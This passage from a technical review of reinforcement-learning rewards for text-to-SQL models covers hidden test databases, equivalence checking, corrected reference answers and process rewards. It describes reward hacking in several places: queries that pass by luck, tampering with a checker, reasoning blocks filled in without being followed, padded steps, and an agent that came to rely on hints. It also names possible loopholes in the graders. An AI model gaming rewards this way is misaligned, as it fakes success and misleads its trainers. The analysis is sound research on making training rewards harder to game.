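The researchers think the two rewards were too similar to make much difference. In training, 84% to 88% of attempts passed on the original database, and only 5% to 8% of those passes were lucky, so the rewards disagreed on about 5% to 7% of attempts. In one run of 240 groups, the hidden-copy reward gave GRPO something to learn from in only two more groups than the ordinary reward would have. This explanation fits the test results for seed 0, where lucky queries made up about 5% of all attempts before training and after training with either reward. It also implies that most of the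 3.2-point gap is noise.

There is related evidence from programming. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted the reward on purpose while training models to write Python. Reversing every score in a random 20% of groups cost an 8-billion-parameter model less than a point on average, although the interval allows a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing a group's scores reverses its advantages, so if this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

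$$
(1-p)\hat A - p\hat A = (1-2p)\hat A .
$$

At a 20% error rate, the signal is weaker but still in the right direction. Errors from lucky queries don't average out, because the grader makes the same mistake every time it sees the same bug on the same data. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with random errors don't cover this.

### Hard questions and planted answers

The rewards should differ more on questions where most passes are lucky than on ordinary questions, where they rarely disagreed. On the 36 such questions that Rai and colleagues used, training with the ordinary reward had raised the share of lucky passes among all attempts by 14 percentage points. With the strict hidden-copy reward, the share barely changed, from 52.9% to 53.3%.

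The strict reward stopped lucky queries from becoming more common, at least in this single pair of runs, but it did not teach the model to write correct ones. Verified accuracy was 6.3% with the strict reward and 7.1% with the ordinary one, both lower than before training. One possible reason is that GRPO can reinforce a correct query only if the model writes one, and it rarely did on these questions.

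Scoring on hidden databases may help more with larger models. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) found that wrong queries kept earning rewards throughout the training of Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. For programming problems, *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that tests that are better at detecting subtle bugs can greatly improve a model trained on them.

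None of these experiments tests the hidden copies against exploits, because the small models didn't produce any. Rai and colleagues planted the table of saved reports to provide such a test. They put the same table into every hidden copy, where its answers were out of date, and 35 of the 353 worked examples taught the model to read it.

| | Ordinary reward | Strict hidden-copy reward |
|---|---|---|
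| Attempts that read the table, early in training | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Attempts that read the table, late in training | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Attempts reading the table that earned the reward | 39 of 60 | 0 of 26 |
| Verified accuracy after training | 15.4% | 12.9% |

The hidden copies worked as intended, since no attempt that read the table earned the strict reward. But reading the table also became less common under the ordinary reward, so the pilot can't show whether hidden copies would stop an exploit that was spreading. Testing that requires an exploit that earns more reward than solving the task honestly.

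Exploits sometimes grow even when they start out much rarer. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and a way to tamper with the program that checked their answers. When just 1% of the worked examples contained such cheating, it came back during reinforcement learning. Tampering with the checker presumably works on every puzzle, unlike a table that covers half of the questions.

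### Test databases written by language models

Rai and colleagues wrote their edits by hand for one kind of shop. Doing this for a benchmark with dozens of databases would be a lot of work. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) uses language models to write the test data instead. One model picks the tables and columns that the question seems to need, and another fills them with rows. A critic then scores the data for qualities such as variety and valid links between tables, and sends it back for up to three rounds of improvement.

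The models see the question and the schema, but not the reference query or the agent's query. An agent therefore can't influence them through what it writes, though it might influence a language model that acts as a judge. The grader still needs the reference query to score an answer.

Habibollah and Rafiei regraded ten systems, requiring a match on both the original database and the new one. Scores on BIRD fell by 5 to 9 points. On Spider 2.0, a harder set of business questions, GPT 5.4's score fell by up to 14 points from 40%. On the original Spider, Graphix overtook C3, which had been slightly ahead. Using the older test suites, Rai and colleagues also found far fewer answers that matched only by luck from Graphix than from C3, so two quite different methods gave consistent results.

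Some of these drops may be unfair to the systems. Data generated by a language model, like random data, can break an unwritten business rule, and a correct query may then fail. The generated data can also let wrong queries pass. On 18% of the BIRD questions, the reference query returned nothing on the best set of new databases, so any other query that returned nothing would match it. In a sample of 84 such failures, 40 came from leaving out a table or column that the reference query used. Most of the others came from mismatched values, such as `owner` where the query used `OWNER`.

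A grader can also skip the database and ask a language model to imagine one on which the two queries would return different results. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tested this on queries that call AI models from within SQL. The language model caught every wrong query, including one with a missing `DISTINCT`, but rejected about 32% of the correct ones. With real copies of the database, the grader can run both queries instead of relying on a model's guess about the results.

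Live use provides no reference query, so extra databases are harder to use for checking. Rai and colleagues had the agent answer each question eight times and took the most common result. This raised accuracy by three points, but comparing the results on five databases worked no better than comparing them on one. Attempts that misunderstand the question in the same way will produce matching results on any database.

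When there is a reference query, a grader can also search for a database on which the reference and submitted queries give different results, rather than rely on a prepared copy to expose a difference. *SpotIt* (2025) does this with a solver.

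## Equivalence checking, corrected reference answers and rule-based process rewards

ReViSQL, a University of Illinois project, builds this kind of solver into the training reward. The researchers also corrected the reference queries in their training data and penalised the model for skipping definitions supplied with a question. They describe the work in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*. Thinking Machines, the company whose training service they used, has a shorter account.

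### Searching for a database that separates two queries

ReViSQL's solver comes from He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*. Their program takes two queries, the schema, its rules (for example, that no two orders share a number) and a limit $N$ on the rows in each table. It then looks for a database $D$ that obeys the rules, has at most $N$ rows per table, and satisfies

$$
\mathrm{exec}(y, D) \not\equiv \mathrm{exec}(y^*, D) .
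$$

The program gives every cell a variable and every row a marker for whether the row exists, then writes each query's result as a formula in these variables. A general-purpose logic solver looks for values that make the two results differ, so the program doesn't have to try databases one at a time.

Take the query that counts grocery orders instead of grocery customers, with $N = 2$. The `orders` table has two possible rows, with customers $c_1$ and $c_2$ and categories $g_1$ and $g_2$. The wrong query and the reference query differ only if both rows exist and

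$$
g_1 = g_2 = \text{grocery} \quad \text{and} \quad c_1 = c_2 .
$$

Two grocery orders from Ana satisfy this, so the solver returns them as a counterexample. With $N = 1$ there is no counterexample, so the program would report that the queries are equivalent for tables of at most one row. The program can also expose remembered identifiers. For example, one grocery order with the number 7 distinguishes a filter on orders 1, 2 and 4 from a filter on groceries.

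ReViSQL runs this check only on queries that already match the reference on the original database. In a pilot run of 300 training steps, VeriEQL refuted 32.8% of these matches on average. The share ranged from 28.8% to 38.4% and didn't fall as the model improved. In one case, the question was how much a customer spends on average per book order. The model averaged the prices of single items, which gave the right number only because each of the customer's orders contained one item.

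Rai and colleagues found that only 5% to 8% of passes in their main training runs were lucky. They used different questions, but the comparators may also explain some of the gap. ReViSQL normally compares results as sets, which ignores duplicate rows, whereas VeriEQL counts them. A query that lists Ana twice when the reference answer lists her once can therefore pass ReViSQL's check and fail VeriEQL's.

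The reward for a query's result is

$$
\rho = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the results differ on the original database},\\ 0.8 & \text{if they match but VeriEQL finds a counterexample},\\ 1 & \text{if they match and it finds none.}\end{cases}
$$

A deduction of 0.2 looks small, but its effect depends on the other attempts in the group. These are the advantages under GRPO:

| Group of six attempts | Each correct query | Each lucky query | Each wrong query |
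|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, one lucky, three wrong | +1.13 | +0.71 | −0.99 |
| Three correct, three lucky | +1.00 | −1.00 | |
| One lucky, five wrong | | +2.24 | −0.45 |

When every attempt matches, the deduction is the only difference between them, and training discourages the lucky queries at full strength. When the lucky query is the only match, the deduction has no effect, just as with the mean form of the hidden-copy reward. (ReViSQL uses groups of 16 and a variant of GRPO called CISPO, which limits updates differently, so its actual numbers will differ.)

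### What the check misses

ReViSQL sets $N = 2$. Suppose the owner asks which customers have placed at most three orders, and an agent writes a query for those with fewer than three. The query's result is wrong only if some customer has exactly three orders, which is impossible in an orders table of two rows. No customer in the little shop has exactly three orders either, so the wrong query passes both checks.

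A larger gap comes from queries that the solver can't decide. It times out after 30 seconds and doesn't support some SQL features, such as window functions, which compute running totals and similar values. In He and colleagues' own evaluation, the solver settled 77% of 24,455 query pairs. ReViSQL gives the full reward whenever the verdict is inconclusive, so an agent could in principle learn to write queries that the solver can't handle, because those queries never lose the 0.2. The ReViSQL researchers don't report looking for this.

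VeriEQL might not catch even `SELECT 3`, the crudest exploit. Its published grammar builds every query from at least one table, and `SELECT 3` uses none. If VeriEQL treats the query as unsupported, it keeps its full reward.

The solver can also reject a correct query. He and colleagues treat dates and text as whole numbers, and functions on them as unknown functions. The solver may then give a function, such as the one that extracts a year from a date, results that no real database would return. Like a generator of random data, it can also break unwritten business rules, for example by producing an order with two payments for a shop that never accepts instalments.

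These false alarms are a good reason to deduct 0.2 instead of the whole reward. ReViSQL instead cites timeouts and unsupported features as the reason, but its formula already exempts both.

*SpotIt* extends VeriEQL to handle text and dates more exactly, for example by representing a date as a year, a month and a day. When the researchers used it to regrade ten systems on BIRD, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2 points, but they examined the counterexamples and found that the reference query was often the wrong one.

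One question was to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query should have excluded two codes for normal results, `-` and `+-`, but its condition was `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database evaluates the second half as false, so the query excluded only `-`. All ten systems wrote queries that weren't equivalent to the reference. On BIRD's own database, a query that excluded both codes returned the same date of birth as the reference, so execution match would have rewarded it, but an equivalence check would have reduced that reward.

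### Wrong reference queries

The ReViSQL researchers audited about 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set:

| Error | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong reference query | 52.1% |
| Flawed question | 26.2% |
| Wrong definition or other supplied knowledge | 18.2% |
| Question that the database can't answer | 1.5% |
| At least one of these | 61.1% |

Evaluation benchmarks also contain many annotation errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development questions, and in 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow.

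Many of the wrong reference queries contain the same bugs that agents write. One question asked how many male users had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The reference query counted tweets instead of users, and it counted every tweet with more than 10 likes. Other reference queries dropped tied results or included missing values in an average or a maximum.

To see what this does to training, suppose that Ana has placed a second grocery order and that the reference query mistakenly counts orders. It returns 4. Of six attempts, two correctly count customers and get 3, one counts orders and gets 4, and three are wrong in other ways:

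| Attempt | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct query | 3 | 0 | −0.45 |
| The order-counting query | 4 | 1 | +2.24 |
| Each other wrong query | Neither 3 nor 4 | 0 | −0.45 |

If the reference query wrongly counts orders, training discourages correct queries as much as nonsense and strongly reinforces the bug. An equivalence check makes no difference, because a query that also counts orders is equivalent to the reference.

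The researchers saw this effect in a model trained on uncorrected data. It used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it. Annotators' errors follow patterns that a model can learn, unlike the random errors that Plesner and colleagues tested.

Correcting the data took a lot of human work. OpenAI's o3 model reviewed each question first, and 90.6% of the errors it flagged were real, but it found only 24.5% of all the errors. An expert therefore examined every question before reading the model's report, and a second expert checked the corrections. The second expert rejected 16.2% of the first proposals, and some questions needed four rounds.

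The researchers also rewrote questions whose correct answer was empty, so that a query like `SELECT 1 WHERE False` couldn't earn full reward. The model therefore gets no practice at returning an empty answer when that is correct.

One of their automatic tests may have left some errors in place, because it sent a correction back for manual revision if it returned the same result as the original query. Suppose a reference query counts orders when it should count the customers who placed them, but no customer in the database has ordered twice. The corrected query returns the same number and fails the test. If the experts then kept the original, VeriEQL would later reject correct queries because they aren't equivalent to it.

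The gains from the corrected data are large. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 235-billion-parameter model, with plain execution match on both the original and the corrected questions:

| Benchmark | Score with corrected data | Gain over original data |
|---|---|---|
| Arcwise-Plat-SQL | 87.3% | 16.1 points |
| Arcwise-Plat-Full | 88.8% | 11.0 points |
| Spider2-SQLite | 37.0% | 11.8 points |
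| Spider2-Snow | Not given for a single attempt | 14.0 points |

Arcwise-Plat-SQL and Arcwise-Plat-Full are corrected versions of the same 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the reference queries, while Arcwise-Plat-Full also corrects the questions and definitions. The other two belong to Spider 2.0, which the researchers didn't use for training.

Jin and Zhu also worked on ReViSQL, and their earlier study produced the two Arcwise-Plat sets from a first round of corrections by the company Arcwise. Some of the gain on those sets may therefore come from learning the correctors' conventions, such as how to treat ties and missing values. This can't easily explain the gains on Spider 2.0, whose reference queries other people wrote. Those queries contain many errors, which makes the scores less reliable, but errors alone wouldn't favour a model trained on corrected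 data. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* cites gains of 8.2 to 13.9 points from an earlier version of the project, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### Requiring the model to use definitions

BIRD supplies definitions and other hints with many of its questions. One question asks what percentage of a group of recipes is sodium-free, and the supplied hint defines this as `sodium = 0`. The model wrote `sodium < 5` instead, a reasonable definition of "sodium-free" but not the one it was given.

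Execution match penalises this mistake only if some recipe in the database has a sodium value between 0 and 5. Even when the wrong query earns 0, the reward doesn't show which part of the query was wrong. In a pilot analysis, 8 of the model's 33 failures came from ignoring knowledge it had been given.

A *process reward* depends on how the model reaches its answer. ReViSQL's version requires two blocks of text for each question that comes with such knowledge. By its second turn, the model must write a requirement block that turns each piece of knowledge into a condition for the query. With its final answer, it must write a verification block that checks the query against each piece. The reward falls by 0.1 for each missing block. If the model answers on its first turn, the reward falls by 0.1 only if both blocks are missing.

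The rules don't prevent a model from filling in these blocks without following them. The program searches the text for the required blocks but doesn't check whether they are right. For the recipe question, a model could write "sodium must be 0" in the first block and "checked" in the second, then submit a query with `sodium < 5` without any penalty under these rules. VeriEQL might catch the mistake, since the two queries give different results for a recipe with a sodium value of 3, but the penalty is only 0.2.

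Because of the deductions, a correct query without either block earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, the same as a refuted query with both. In a group where every query is wrong, attempts with both blocks earn 0 and those with neither earn −0.2, so training can reinforce only the writing of blocks. This incentive disappears once every attempt includes both blocks, unlike a bonus that an agent can collect repeatedly.

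Some evidence suggests that the model used the blocks properly. After the researchers added the process rewards, only 1 of 23 failures in their pilot came from ignoring the supplied knowledge. But these numbers are small, and the researchers also changed the prompt to ask for the blocks, which alone might have made the model use the definitions more carefully. Training with the new prompt but no penalties would test this.

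A stricter rule could require the condition to appear in the query itself. For the recipe question, a program could parse the final SQL and look for a test that sodium equals 0. It would also have to recognise equivalent conditions, or it would reject correct queries.

### What each change contributed

The main results use Kimi-K2.6. These are its scores on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, with the first two worked out from the differences that the researchers report:

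| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None, but with the new prompt | About 81% |
| Original data, both reward changes | About 74% |
| Corrected data, plain execution match | 88.55% |
| Corrected data, both reward changes | 91.37% |
| The same model, choosing the most common result from 16 attempts | 92.97% |

Training on the original data made the model worse, even with both reward changes and 3.8 times as many questions. On the corrected data, the reward changes added 2.8 points, or 14 of 498 questions. They added 3.8 points on Arcwise-Plat-Full, but that set has mostly the same questions, so the second gain isn't independent evidence.

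The model trained with plain execution match didn't have the new prompt, so the experiments don't separate the effects of the equivalence check, the process rewards and the prompt. Any of the three could account for most of the 2.8-point difference. The researchers also don't report repeated training runs, and in the experiments by Rai and colleagues, changing only the random seed shifted results by more than 2.8 points.

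The benchmark is also a poor test of the equivalence check because it compares results as sets on one database, so a lucky query counts as a success. The check could have greatly reduced the number of lucky queries without raising the score. Running VeriEQL on the finished models' answers would measure the rate of lucky queries directly, but the ReViSQL paper reports such a rate only for the pilot run.

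### The comparison with people

Thinking Machines presents the 92.97% as the first text-to-SQL system score to exceed the human score of 92.96%, a difference of about a twentieth of one question.

The human score of 92.96% also comes from BIRD's own test set, whereas the model answered corrected questions from the development set. People might score higher on the corrected set, because they would no longer lose points for correct answers when the reference was wrong. The researchers call the human figure a proxy, and they don't report testing anyone on Arcwise-Plat-SQL.

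Their statistical claim is more modest than the company's. With 498 questions, the 95% interval for the model's score runs from 90.4% to 94.9%, so they describe the score as statistically indistinguishable from the human figure. The model could still be about 2.5 points worse, even if the human figure applied exactly to these questions.

A much higher score may not show that a model is much better. The researchers examined 64 failures across the two Arcwise-Plat sets and attributed 44 to ambiguous questions. In one, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or the county of Fresno, and the model's query used the city while the reference query used the county. In 12 of the 20 real mistakes, the model left out a filter that the database needed, such as one to exclude rows that didn't describe schools.

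### Other ways to reward steps

Other researchers base their process rewards on the SQL itself. The designs differ in how much an agent can earn without a correct answer:

| Design | What earns or loses reward | What judges it | Size compared with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReViSQL | Including the required blocks | A text search | At most 0.2, against 1 |
| Reward-SQL | Promising partial queries | A trained model | Grows with the number of steps, against 1 |
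| Progress-SQL | A last query closer to the reference than the first | A program that compares the queries | At most 1, against 2 |

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-SQL*, train a model to build a query from named intermediate results, computing each one before continuing. For the grocery question, it could list the grocery orders, then the distinct customers, then count them. A second model scores each partial query between 0 and 1. It is trained on many sampled completions to estimate how often a partial query leads to a result that matches the reference. A wrong completion that matches by luck still counts as a success, so the scores have the same weakness as execution match.

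Let $s_j$ be the score after step $j$ and $w_j$ a weight that is larger when the model was more certain of its words. For a query with $d$ steps, the process reward is

$$
\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_{j \le i} w_j s_j}{\sum_{j \le i} w_j} .
$$

The formula adds up running averages of the step scores, so longer queries tend to earn more. A correct query with two steps that each score 0.9 earns 2.8 (1.8 plus 1 for matching), while a wrong query with six steps that each score 0.5 earns 3.0.

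Zhang and colleagues warn that a badly balanced process reward can lead to reward hacking, and they found that their scorer sometimes rewarded valid steps that didn't advance the query. The weights are meant to reduce credit for such steps, but a low weight only makes a step count for less in the average, and the extra step still adds another average to the sum. Redundant steps were already present in 184 of the 500 example queries written for the start of training.

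Their 8-billion-parameter system reached 70.3% on BIRD's development questions, compared with 63.0% for the same base model trained with plain execution match. The gap can't be attributed entirely to the process reward, because the full system also learned from worked examples in the new format and by default chose the best-scoring of eight attempts. *CAPER* (2026) also adds up step scores, but it gives negative scores to steps that are more likely wrong than right, which discourages padding with doubtful steps but not with harmless ones.

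*Progress-SQL* gives the agent up to four turns during training. After a wrong query, a program compares the query's structure with that of the reference query and returns hints, such as a missing join or a mismatched `DISTINCT`. The episode ends at the first matching result, so an agent whose wrong query matches by chance never gets the hint that would have corrected it.

A matching result on the first turn earns a reward of 2, which halves with each further turn. When the researchers removed the halving, the agent had no reason to get the query right early. Its reward kept rising during training, but it learned to rely on the hints. In the final test, which gave no hints, its accuracy on the standard BIRD benchmark was 47.5%, compared with 64.3% for the agent trained with the halving and 52.3% for the model before training. This is one of the clearest measured cases of reward hacking in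 text-to-SQL training.

Even with the halving, the published formula may reward a bad start. An attempt that is right on the first turn shows no improvement and so loses 0.25. With 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for queries that run, it earns

$$
2 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.25 = 2.75 .
$$

An attempt that succeeds on the second turn earns 1 for the match, the same 1 for format and running, and up to 1 for improvement, for a maximum of 3. It can earn more than 2.75 only if the first query is very unlike the reference and the second is almost identical to it. The researchers describe the maximum reward as falling with each turn, so their code may score a correct first query differently from the formula.
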